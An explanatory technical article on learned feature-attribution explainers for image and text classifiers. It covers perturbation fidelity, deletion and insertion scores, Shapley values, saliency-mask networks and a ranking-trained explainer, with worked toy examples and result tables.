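# Learned feature-attribution explainers trained on deletion and perturbation fidelity

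## What is an amortized explainer, and what is perturbation fidelity?

An amortized explainer is a neural network that explains the predictions of another model, called the target model. For example, the target model might be an image classifier that gives a 0.9 probability that a photograph shows a dog. For the same photograph, the explainer outputs an attribution, which is a set of numbers, one for each input feature, representing how important that feature was to the 0.9. Features can be pixels, square patches of an image, words in a text or columns in a table. The explainer needs only one forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output.

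No one has a set of correct attributions to train an amortized explainer on, so the training signal comes from perturbation. Researchers hide some features, rerun the target model and record how much its prediction changes. Perturbation fidelity is the agreement between an explanation and these recorded changes. An attribution has high fidelity if hiding its top-ranked features changes the output a lot and hiding the others changes it little. Most of the disputes about learned explainers arise because researchers use this agreement both to train explainers and to evaluate them.

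*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods that explain an already trained model into propagation methods, perturbation methods and learned explainers, which are the least explored. Propagation methods read gradients, activations or attention weights inside the target model, so they are fast but depend on its architecture. Perturbation methods hide features and observe how the output changes, which is slow because every explanation takes many runs. A learned explainer moves that computation into a training phase.

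### Hiding a feature

A mask is an array of values from 0 to 1, one per feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 hides it. A neural network usually cannot accept an input with missing features, so a fill value replaces whatever the mask hides. For an input x, a mask m and a fill r, the masked input is m·x + (1 − m)·r, computed feature by feature, so a mask value of 0.5 gives an equal blend of the input and the fill.

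The choice of fill affects the result. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that the shape of a region pasted onto a plain grey canvas can mislead the classifier. If the region is oval, for example, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it has fewer sharp edges. Blurring works badly for removal, though, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

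The value function v(S) generalises all this. It gives the target model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common definitions:

- The single-reference value puts one fixed fill, such as black, in place of the missing features.
- The marginal value averages the output over many fills, for instance values taken from other inputs in the data.
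- The conditional value averages only over fills that could plausibly occur together with the features in S.

Suppose the input is a patient record and S contains only a height of 190 cm. Unlike the conditional value, the marginal value will pair that height with the weights of small children. The two values agree only when the features are statistically independent. The conditional value is harder to compute because it requires a model of which features go together. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should report which value function they used.

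### Deletion and insertion scores

The most common fidelity scores for images, deletion and insertion, come from Petsiuk and colleagues. To compute the deletion score, an evaluator sorts the pixels by attribution, replaces the top few with the fill value, runs the target model and records the probability of the class in question, repeating until no original pixels remain. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels, most important first, so a high area is good.

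Take an invented photograph of a dog in four tiles, which an attribution ranks in the order head, body, grass, sky. Suppose the target model gives these probabilities for "dog", with the same fill value in both directions:

| Tiles removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the four deletion segments have average heights of 0.7, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. Each segment covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the deletion score is a quarter of that sum, or 0.325. The insertion segments have average heights of 0.35, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9, which give an insertion score of 0.70. If the attribution had ranked the tiles in the opposite order, deletion would have produced the insertion values in reverse, and the deletion score would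 have been a poor 0.70. Schinagl and colleagues instead average the values after each step, which gives 0.225 for deletion and 0.80 for insertion. With tens of thousands of pixels, the two formulas give nearly the same scores.

Different methods often get similar scores. Petsiuk and colleagues explained the standard classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method, scored 0.123 and 0.677. They used a constant fill for deletion and a blur for insertion, and they note that the blur raises every method's insertion score, so scores from studies with different fills are not comparable.

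Schinagl and colleagues observe that both scores depend only on the order of the features. An attribution that gives the head 97% of the credit scores the same as one that gives it 26%, provided both rank the features in the same order.

### The Shapley value

Where the size of each contribution matters as well as the order, many researchers use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players and v is the payoff. Imagine adding the features one at a time in some order and noting how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, write it as a sum over subsets, which in the notation used so far is

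$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

N is the set of all d features, and S runs over every subset that leaves out i. Dividing by the binomial coefficient, which counts the subsets of the same size as S, gives each size equal total weight. With three features, the change in v from adding i has weight 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S containing one other feature, and 1/3 when S contains both. The Shapley values of all the features add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the predictions with all features known and with none known. A feature that never changes v has a Shapley value of zero.

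A toy case with three features lets us check the main explainers by hand. Let v be 0.8 if feature 1 or feature 2 (or both) is present, plus 0.2 if feature 3 is present. For example, features 1 and 2 might be the words "superb" and "wonderful" in a film review, either of which is enough for a sentiment classifier to label the review positive, and feature 3 might be an exclamation mark that adds a little to the score.

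| Features known (S) | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 |
| 1, 2 | 0.8 |
| 1, 3 | 1.0 |
| 2, 3 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 |

Features 1 and 2 are redundant, so how much one adds depends on whether the other is already present. This means there is no obvious single number for the importance of either.

### Computing an explanation, or predicting it

Three features have only eight subsets, but an image cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹, so in practice everyone samples. KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on sampled subsets. By default, it uses 2,440 samples for 196 features (Covert, Kim and colleagues, *Stochastic Amortization*, 2024). RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, averages random masks weighted by the target model's response to each. It used 4,000 masked images per explanation for one classifier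 and 8,000 for ResNet50. These methods reuse nothing from one input to the next, so each new image needs just as many samples.

Amortization spreads computation across many inputs. Similar inputs tend to have similar explanations, so a network can learn to map inputs to explanations. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to variational inference, a branch of statistics that requires solving the same kind of optimization problem for every data point. In one such application, Amos found that a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

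A fair comparison must include the computation used to train the network. Covert and colleagues gave both approaches the same total computation on images of 196 patches. Direct estimation used 2,440 KernelSHAP samples per image, while amortization used 2,257 per image and the remaining computation to train a network. The network's estimates had lower error at every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. This result concerns accuracy in estimating Shapley values and doesn't show whether the chosen v was a good one.

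The usual design, which Amos calls fully amortized, also gives up a safeguard for speed, because it does not use the objective after training. The explainer produces an attribution for a new input without hiding any of its features or querying the target model about it. The attribution is a prediction of what such tests would show, and on unusual inputs it can be wrong without any visible sign.

### Search and regression

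An explainer network can be trained on perturbations in two ways. In a search design, the network proposes a mask, which is applied to the input, and the loss falls when the target model's prediction changes as desired. The goal may be for the prediction to collapse when the mask hides the important region, or for the model to predict confidently when only that region is visible. The loss must also penalise the size of the region, since otherwise the network could succeed by showing or hiding the whole image. In a regression design, researchers first measure the effects of hiding features, then train the network to reproduce those measurements, or attributions derived from them, by minimising the error.

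*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses plain regression to train an explainer for text classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model. A sampling method computes Shapley scores for a training set of texts, and the network then fits a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) by squared error. The training scores can be rough. Covert and colleagues trained on KernelSHAP estimates from only 512 samples per image, and their network's predictions were closer to the true values than those estimates were. Random errors in the training scores average out over many images, but the network learns any systematic errors.

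Amos instead distinguishes methods that fit known solutions from methods that minimise an objective directly. Covert and colleagues follow him and class FastSHAP as objective-based, alongside the early saliency networks, because it is trained without precomputed Shapley values. But FastSHAP's loss is a squared error against measured values of v, and it does not reward masks for changing the prediction. FastSHAP therefore belongs with the regression methods when the question is what a network can gain by exploiting the target model.

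The two designs fail in different ways. A search network usually needs gradients through the target model, and it can settle on a mask that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. Its training objective also rewards any mask that moves the prediction, for whatever reason. Regression can work from the target model's outputs alone, but with a squared-error loss the network may average several equally correct answers into a wrong one, or give every input the same output. *GRAIL* (2026), on explaining time-series models, reports that a convolutional network trained with FastSHAP's loss did the latter, converging to the mean of its targets when it had no extra input channel giving each time step's position.

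### Fidelity, plausibility and scores as targets

An explanation can look right to people and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the first property plausibility and define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Human ratings and comparisons with human-drawn regions both measure plausibility. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, an attribution that highlights the road is faithful, but Petsiuk and colleagues note that it would be penalised if scored against a box around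 the car.

Perturbation fidelity involves no human judgment, but it is still not the same as faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests erasing the top-ranked features assume the parts of an input contribute independently. Features 1 and 2 in the table above violate this assumption.

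A proxy can also become less reliable once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this happens to explanation scores. A score may track quality for the methods researchers first checked it on, but later methods built to raise the score differ from those, so it may not track their quality. This concern is especially strong for a network trained on a fidelity score, because its training optimizes the score directly.

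Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that an explanation's score can rise sharply while the explanation stays the same. They used comprehensiveness, the drop in a text classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted, which is equivalent to a deletion curve with a single step. They built a wrapper around the classifier to detect whether a text has had words removed. The wrapper sends complete texts to the original classifier, but sets the confidence in the original label to zero for texts with the highlights deleted. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights on complete reviews. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best of the ordinary methods, scored 0.38 without it.

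Hsia and colleagues modified the target model, whereas an amortized explainer can only choose the mask. But the weakness they used also exists in ordinary classifiers, because a classifier trained only on whole photographs can output almost anything for masked ones. If some masks cause a large drop for reasons unrelated to the dog, an explainer rewarded for large drops can learn to output those masks, which will improve its deletion score without explaining the original photograph any better.

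## How does a network learn to predict saliency masks?

A saliency mask marks the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. Before anyone trained networks to predict such masks, the usual approach was to optimise a separate mask for each image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, start with one photograph and one class c. They adjust the mask by gradient descent until hiding a small region makes the probability of c collapse, which they call the deletion game:

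$$\min_m\ \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(\Phi(x,m))$$

Φ(x, m) is the masked input, and f_c is the probability that the target model gives to class c. The first term adds up how much of the image the mask hides, and λ sets how heavily this is penalized. In the reverse setup, called the preservation game, the mask must show as little of the image as possible while keeping f_c high.

Each explanation took 300 steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the target model. The optimiser also tends to find small adversarial patterns that disrupt the classifier's output without hiding the object. To discourage these, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse 28 × 28 mask, enlarged it, penalised jagged edges and shifted the image slightly at random. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many feature-hiding methods into one framework, describes these tricks as key to visually compelling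 results.

The masks sometimes showed that a classifier had learned something unexpected. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred each object by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did, perhaps because the training photographs for that class contain more spoons than jars. Across 3,558 animal photographs, the masks marked eyes as more important than feet in all 76 classes.

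In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a network on many images to predict masks, rather than fitting a mask to each image separately. They argue that a mask fitted to one image overfits to it. Preventing this takes a heavy smoothness penalty, which blurs the mask. Researchers still optimise masks one image at a time. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, fits a soft mask together with a learnable limit on its size.

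### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal define two regions that an explanation might show. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In their photograph of a group of seals, the sufficient region contained little more than part of one whiskered face, yet the classifier was over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to include the evidence from all the seals.

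The film review in the earlier toy case works the same way. "Superb" alone is sufficient for a score of 0.8. Deleting it doesn't destroy the prediction, because "wonderful" is still there, so the destroying region must contain both words. If the classifier needed both words, deleting either one would destroy the prediction, and the sufficient region would have to contain both.

Dabkowski and Gal look for one region that does well on both definitions, where the mask is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Let p be the probability of class c when only the region is visible, and q its probability when the region is hidden. The loss then has four terms:

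$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(m)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{AV}(m)-\log p+\lambda_3\,q^{\lambda_4}$$

- The smoothness term TV(m) sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so a speckled mask costs more than a solid one.
- The area term AV(m) is the average mask value.
- The keep term, −log p, is small when the classifier still recognises the class from the region alone. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.
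- The lose term is small when the classifier no longer recognises the class after the region has gone. With λ₄ set to 0.3, a remaining probability of 0.01 still counts as 0.25 before weighting, so training keeps pushing it down.

The paper gives the weights as λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001 and λ₃ = 5. The average mask value cannot exceed 1, so an area term weighted by λ₂ would add at most 0.001 to the loss. The paper may list the first two weights in the wrong order.

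A simplified version of the loss for the film review shows what each term does. It has an area weight of 1.5, sets λ₃ and λ₄ to 1, and omits the smoothness term, which has little meaning for three words.

| Features shown | Area | Keep | Lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | ∞ | 1.00 | ∞ |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.42 |
| 1, 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
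| 1, 2, 3 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The full loss is lowest when the mask shows both adjectives and leaves out the exclamation mark. Without the area term, the best mask shows everything, with a loss of zero. Without the lose term, the best mask shows only one of the adjectives, with a loss of 0.72, so a reader wouldn't learn that the other was just as good. Without the keep term, the best mask is empty, with a loss of 1.00, because showing the two words would add more to the area term than the drop in the score would subtract from the loss. With a slightly lower area weight, the best mask would show both adjectives again, but the loss would then amount to the deletion game.

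Without the smoothness term, an image mask can become a faint pattern that changes the prediction while the object stays visible. Dabkowski and Gal also choose the fill at random each time they apply a mask, which makes such patterns harder to learn.

### The masking network

The network that produces the masks is a U-Net, a design first used to outline structures in medical images. Its encoder shrinks the image into increasingly coarse feature maps. Its decoder enlarges the coarsest map step by step, adding the encoder's map of the same size at each step to restore fine edges. Dabkowski and Gal used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet as the encoder and froze its weights, so they had to train only the decoder and a class selector.

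The class selector lets a user request a mask for a particular class. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the encoder's coarsest map is a 7 × 7 grid with a vector of features X_ij in each cell. The selector stores a learned vector C_s for each class s and multiplies the features in each cell by σ(X_ij·C_s), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This leaves the features almost unchanged in cells that match the class and shrinks them in the others. The decoder uses this filtered grid to build a mask at a quarter of the image's resolution, which is then enlarged. The finished network processes more than 100 images a second on a standard graphics card.

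At first the network ignored the selector. The requested class was always the true label, so the network could do well by masking the dominant object whatever the request. Dabkowski and Gal therefore requested a wrong class in 30% of training cases and applied only the area term of the loss to those. An empty mask minimizes that term, so the network had to use the selector to determine when to output one. After this change, a request for "Irish setter" on a photograph without one produced no mask.

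Training the network to output an empty mask when the requested class is absent has a drawback for explanation, because the image's label determines which classes count as absent, regardless of what the target model predicts. If the target model mistakes a fox for an Irish setter, a user would want to see what caused the mistake, but the network has been trained to output an empty mask for "Irish setter" when the image doesn't contain one.

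### Finding the object and finding the evidence

Dabkowski and Gal tested the masks mainly by object localisation. They drew the tightest box around each thresholded mask and counted it as correct if its overlap with a human-drawn box around the object was more than half of the total area the two covered. With ResNet-50 as the target model, the error on the ImageNet validation photographs was 36.7%. A fully supervised method, trained on human-drawn boxes, reached 34.3%. For GoogLeNet, an older classifier, their network's error was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's per-image masks.

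This is a good localisation result for a network that never trained on bounding boxes, but it is weak evidence that the masks show what the classifier used. ImageNet photographs tend to have one large object in the middle, and a fixed central box covering half the image has an error of only 46.3%. More importantly, a classifier can rely on the surroundings, like the one that recognises cars from the road, or on only a small part of the object. A faithful mask can then fail the localisation test, while an unfaithful mask of the whole object passes. Fong and Vedaldi therefore did not expect the deletion game, which selects minimal parts and spurious cues, to do particularly well at localisation.

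The network could also find objects with little help from the target model. Its encoder is itself an ImageNet classifier and stays the same whichever model the network is explaining. The masks do depend somewhat on the target. Those for AlexNet, a weaker classifier, were larger and had an error of 39.8%, and Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet needs more evidence to recognise an object. But the masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, perhaps because the two classifiers use the same evidence, or perhaps because the masking network finds the object in both cases. Localisation scores do not show which explanation is right. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that a learned mask predictor is an additional model that itself needs to be validated.

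### Masks for no classifier in particular

In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) looked for all the evidence that any classifier could use, instead of explaining one classifier. They illustrated the difference with a data set in which every image is two identical copies side by side. One classifier might use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. The correct explanation of either classifier covers only the half it uses, while a map of all the evidence covers both.

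Their loss is simpler than Dabkowski and Gal's, with no class selector, keep term or smoothness term. In place of the lose term, it rewards high entropy in the prediction once the region is hidden, so that the probability is spread over many classes. They chose entropy because a mask can lower the score of the correct class just by changing the prediction from one breed of dog to another. The area penalty applies only when hiding the region has changed the classifier's prediction.

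Żołna and colleagues made their larger change to the classifier. They kept training it on both complete and masked photographs, stored up to 30 earlier versions, and drew one of these at each step to train the masking network. A pattern that fools one version is less likely to fool the rest. Replacing a single fixed classifier with this pool cut localisation error from 53.5% to 36.1% with an entropy loss, and from 75.9% to 37.3% with an ordinary classification loss. On average, the pool made more difference than the choice of loss.

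They also filled the hidden regions with colours from the surrounding pixels and ran dozens of other classifiers on the resulting images. Accuracy rose sharply on the photographs masked by the fixed-classifier network, but not on those masked by the network trained on the pool. This suggests that the fixed-classifier network's masks had left much of the object in place.

In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues trained both the classifier and the masking network on 800 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Localisation error was 37.4% to 38.0% on those classes and 37.9% to 40.0% on the other 200, depending on the group. The classifier had no output for the 200 unseen classes, so the masks could not have been explaining correct predictions of those classes. A network can therefore localise objects well by learning what objects look like in general.

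In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) tested these design choices one at a time. Their masking network is very small, with two convolutional layers, and takes the classifier's internal activations as input. On a held-out set of 50,000 photographs, combining a keep term with an entropy term for the hidden region gave the best results, with errors of 35.7% for a fixed classifier and 33.4% for a pool. Lowering the score of the correct class instead of raising entropy gave errors of 38.0% and 33.8%. With a fixed classifier, each hidden-region term did extremely poorly on its own.

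Localisation did not improve when a neural network filled the hidden region with plausible content, or when the mask was forced to be strictly 0 or 1. The choice of classifier layers did affect it. With a fixed classifier, a masking network that received only the earliest of five layers had an error of 48.2%, while one that received the last two had 36.1%. Training on ten photographs per class gave an error of 38.5%, against 35.8% after full training. These results suggest that the later layers already contain most of the information about where the object is, leaving the masking network little to learn.

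The table compares the errors on the ImageNet validation set. The comparison is rough, because Dabkowski and Gal gave their network the true label of each image, while the other learned methods used only the image.

| Method | Classifier used in training | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Central box | none | 46.3% |
| Fong and Vedaldi, one mask per image | fixed | 43.1% |
| Dabkowski and Gal | fixed | 36.7% |
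| Żołna and colleagues, baseline | fixed | 53.5% |
| Żołna and colleagues, full method | pool | 36.1% |
| Phang and colleagues | fixed | 39.7% |
| Phang and colleagues | pool | 35.8% |

In both studies that compared training on a fixed classifier with training on a pool of classifiers, the pool gave lower localisation error. However, Phang and colleagues warn that masks trained on a pool may be inadequate for interpreting any specific classifier. Choosing an explainer by localisation error could therefore favour one less suited to explaining a particular model.

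Phang and colleagues also checked that the masks depend on the classifier. As they randomised its weights layer by layer, the masks became less and less like the originals. This rules out a masking network that ignores the classifier altogether, but little else, because the masking network takes the classifier's activations as input, and scrambling those would change almost anything computed from them.

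### One mask for every class

The Explainer in *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) again uses a fixed classifier, and it handles photographs containing several kinds of object. It outputs a separate mask for every class in one forward pass, so it needs no class selector. During training, Stalder and colleagues merge the masks of all the classes present in a photograph by taking the largest value at each pixel. The keep term penalizes the classifier's errors on the merged region for every class, present or absent, and an entropy term applies to the rest of the image.

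Only the area and smoothness terms apply to the masks of absent classes, which pushes those masks towards empty, much as the fake-class trick does. The area loss also sets a minimum and maximum size for the mask of each class present, and within that range it only mildly penalises larger masks. The idea comes from *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), which describes a per-image method that fixes the mask's area in advance and then searches for the best mask of that size.

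Stalder and colleagues tested whether the masks were specific to a class by applying different masks to photographs containing cats and measuring the probability that the classifier VGG-16 gave to "cat".

| Mask applied to cat photographs | Explainer | Dabkowski and Gal's loss | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| "cat" | 60.6% | 72.6% | 43.7% |
| "dog" | 6.3% | 59.2% | 9.0% |

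Stalder and colleagues could not use Dabkowski and Gal's original network on photographs with several classes, so they trained their own architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss. The resulting "dog" mask left most of the evidence for the cat visible. This comparison tests the loss without the original class selector.

They also compared the masks with human-drawn outlines of the objects. On VOC-2007, a data set with 20 classes, the Explainer's masks for VGG-16 matched the outlines on 74.6% of pixels, against 59.6% with Dabkowski and Gal's loss. But an empty mask scores 66.3%, because most of each photograph is background. On COCO-2014, a larger and harder data set, an empty mask scores 70.4%, better than the Explainer's 69.9% for VGG-16 and 65.3% for ResNet-50.

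The gain in speed is much clearer. The Explainer produced masks for 210 photographs in 8 seconds, while RISE took an hour and a quarter and extremal perturbations took almost six hours. Training the Explainer took up to 12 hours on VOC-2007. At those rates, the time saved makes up for the training time after about 2,000 photographs compared with RISE, or about 420 compared with extremal perturbations.

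Some of the masks seem to reflect the classifier. Masks for trains include the tracks, which appear in most training photographs of trains. In one photograph without a bottle, the Explainer marked a region for "bottle", and the classifier had given that class a probability of over 60%. Going by the training labels alone, that mask should have been empty. In a few other cases, the largest mask belonged to a class that the classifier did not rate highest. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the Explainer may have learned to detect the objects in these cases better than the classifier. If so, its masks for those photographs misdescribe the model they are meant to explain.

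### Changes to the loss since 2025

In *P-TAME*, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025) use the class that the target model predicts instead of the label, which removes one way the masks could misrepresent the model. Their loss has keep, area and smoothness terms, and the area term covers the predicted class and a random sample of other classes. The features come from a separate frozen classifier, such as a small ResNet, so the same procedure works for any image classifier. Training by gradient descent still needs gradients through the target model. They tested the method on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, and report that it matches or outperforms earlier methods.

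P-TAME's loss has no term for the hidden region, so, as with the film review, the network has no reason to show a second piece of evidence when one is enough. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a design in which the classifier receives only the masked image. Its masks show features sufficient for the prediction but do not describe the whole decision process.

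Other recent work makes the keep term stricter. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) trains a small network to output a binary mask, using a loss that compares the classifier's activations layer by layer, as well as its outputs, on the masked and original images. *EXP-CAM* (2025) applies the same idea to several convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A mask that preserves the prediction but changes how the classifier reaches it should do badly on this loss, because the intermediate activations would differ. But the intermediate layers also respond to parts of the image that don't affect the prediction, and the loss rewards the mask for showing those parts too.

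## What happens when an explainer is trained on the deletion and insertion scores themselves?

The masking networks described so far output one region per class, and most need an area penalty in their loss to keep that region small. Deletion and insertion scores evaluate a complete ranking of the features, so a network trained on them does not have to choose a region size. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why researchers use such scores to judge attributions but not to generate them. Their method, MDA, spends over 13 seconds per image searching for the best-scoring order of patches. Schinagl and colleagues instead train a network to produce a high-scoring ranking in one forward pass, a method they call Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA).

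An earlier paper, *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), also trains on the two scores, but it fine-tunes the classifier so that an existing explanation method scores better on it. AHA leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only the explainer.

### Making a ranking trainable

Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when the explainer's output changes slightly. Deletion and insertion scores provide no useful gradient because they depend only on the order of the attributions. Suppose the dog's head has an attribution of 0.90 and its body 0.70. Raising the body's attribution to 0.71 doesn't change the order, so the scores stay the same and the gradient is zero. The scores jump when the body's attribution overtakes the head's, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

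An order can be written as a square table of zeros and ones, with a row for each feature and a column for each place in the ranking. Every row and every column contains exactly one 1. Adding up the first k columns gives the mask that selects the top k features. AHA replaces this table with a soft version, in which the entries lie between 0 and 1 and each row and column still adds up to 1. It builds the soft table in four steps:

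1. Each place in the ranking gets a target value. For N features these are 1, (N − 1)/N and so on down to 1/N. The similarity between feature i and place j is −(aᵢ − pⱼ)², where aᵢ is the attribution and pⱼ is the target value.
2. Random noise from the Gumbel distribution is added to every similarity, so that the explainer tries out different orders during training.
3. The results are divided by a temperature τ and exponentiated, which makes them all positive.
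4. Each row is divided by its sum, then each column by its sum. Thirty rounds of this bring all the sums close to 1.

Mena, Belanger and colleagues (2018) introduced this procedure, called Gumbel-Sinkhorn, in *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* and used it to sort numbers and solve jigsaw puzzles. They proved that without noise, and barring ties, the soft table approaches the best exact matching of features to places as τ approaches zero. With AHA's similarities, the best matching is the sorted order.

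An example with two regions shows the effect of the temperature. The dog has an attribution of 0.9 and the background has 0.1. The target values are 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The last two columns give each region's share of first place after the row and column steps, without noise.

| Region | Similarity to first place | Similarity to second place | Share of first place, τ = 1 | Share of first place, τ = 0.1 |
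|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.01 | −0.16 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Background | −0.81 | −0.16 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

These shares are also the soft mask for the top region. At τ = 0.1, the first deletion step replaces 98% of the dog and 2% of the background with the fill value. For two regions, the dog's share is 1/(1 + e^(−g/2τ)), where g is the gap between the two attributions. The share rises smoothly with g, which provides a gradient for training the explainer.

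Mena and colleagues warn that the gradient vanishes almost everywhere if τ is too small, while a large τ gives tables far from any real order. In the example, a τ of 0.01 puts the dog's share within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, so small changes in the gap have no visible effect. A τ of 10 gives a share of 0.51, so the first deletion step would fade the dog and the background almost equally.

Schinagl and colleagues use τ = 1 and report that values from 0.5 to 2 give similar results. One reason may be that the explainer can sharpen the masks by spacing its attributions further apart. In the formula above, a gap of 8 at τ = 1 has the same effect as a gap of 0.8 at τ = 0.1. Schinagl and colleagues argue that training rewards this spacing because near-ties produce masks that mix the object with the background and flatten both curves.

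### The loss

The soft masks go into the deletion and insertion formulas in place of the hard ones. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{del}}\cdot\text{deletion}_{\text{soft}}-\lambda_{\text{ins}}\cdot\text{insertion}_{\text{soft}}$$

Both weights are 1. Gradients flow from the target model's output back through the masked images and the soft table to the explainer. This makes AHA a search design, trained to find the ranking that moves the prediction most, without correct attributions to imitate. Each point on the insertion curve acts like Dabkowski and Gal's keep term, and each point on the deletion curve acts like their lose term. The kth mask always covers k features in total, so the loss needs no area penalty.

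The film review from the earlier toy case shows why AHA uses both scores. Features 1 and 2 are the adjectives, and feature 3 is the exclamation mark. The values below use hard masks and the average after each step. Swapping the adjectives doesn't change the values, so the three rows cover all six orders.

| Order | Deletion | Insertion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.40 | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.60 | 0.93 | −0.33 |
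| 3, 1, 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | −0.20 |

Insertion alone would rank the exclamation mark second, because once one adjective is visible the other adds nothing. Deletion alone would put both adjectives first, because the prediction holds until both are removed, and here the combined loss does the same. The combined loss still requires one adjective to rank above the other, although they are equally important, and the size of the gap between them doesn't measure their contributions.

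### Ranking regions instead of pixels

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a full soft table would have about 2.5 billion entries. AHA instead lays a grid over the attribution map, averages the attributions in each square and ranks the squares. At each training step, it randomly chooses between 7 and 28 squares per side, which makes each square between 32 and 8 pixels wide, and shifts the grid by a random amount. This keeps the explainer from adapting to a fixed grid and is meant to stop it from exploiting individual pixels.

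Computing each complete curve on the finest grid would take 784 masked images. Schinagl and colleagues use only 16 evenly spaced steps, hiding or restoring many squares at once. Increasing the number of steps from 4 to 16 improved the insertion score steadily, and increasing it to 32 added little. They also add a small penalty for isolated peaks in the attribution map.

The random grid helps somewhat. On correctly classified photographs, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.715 with random grids, compared with 0.671 for a fixed grid of 7 squares per side, 0.698 for 14 and 0.710 for 28. The grid is needed only for training, and the finished explainer gives every pixel its own attribution.

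### Results on ImageNet

The main target model is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts each photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Schinagl and colleagues trained the explainer for one pass over the ImageNet training set and tested it on all 50,000 validation photographs. The scores below are for the model's predicted class and are averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred fills.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
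|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
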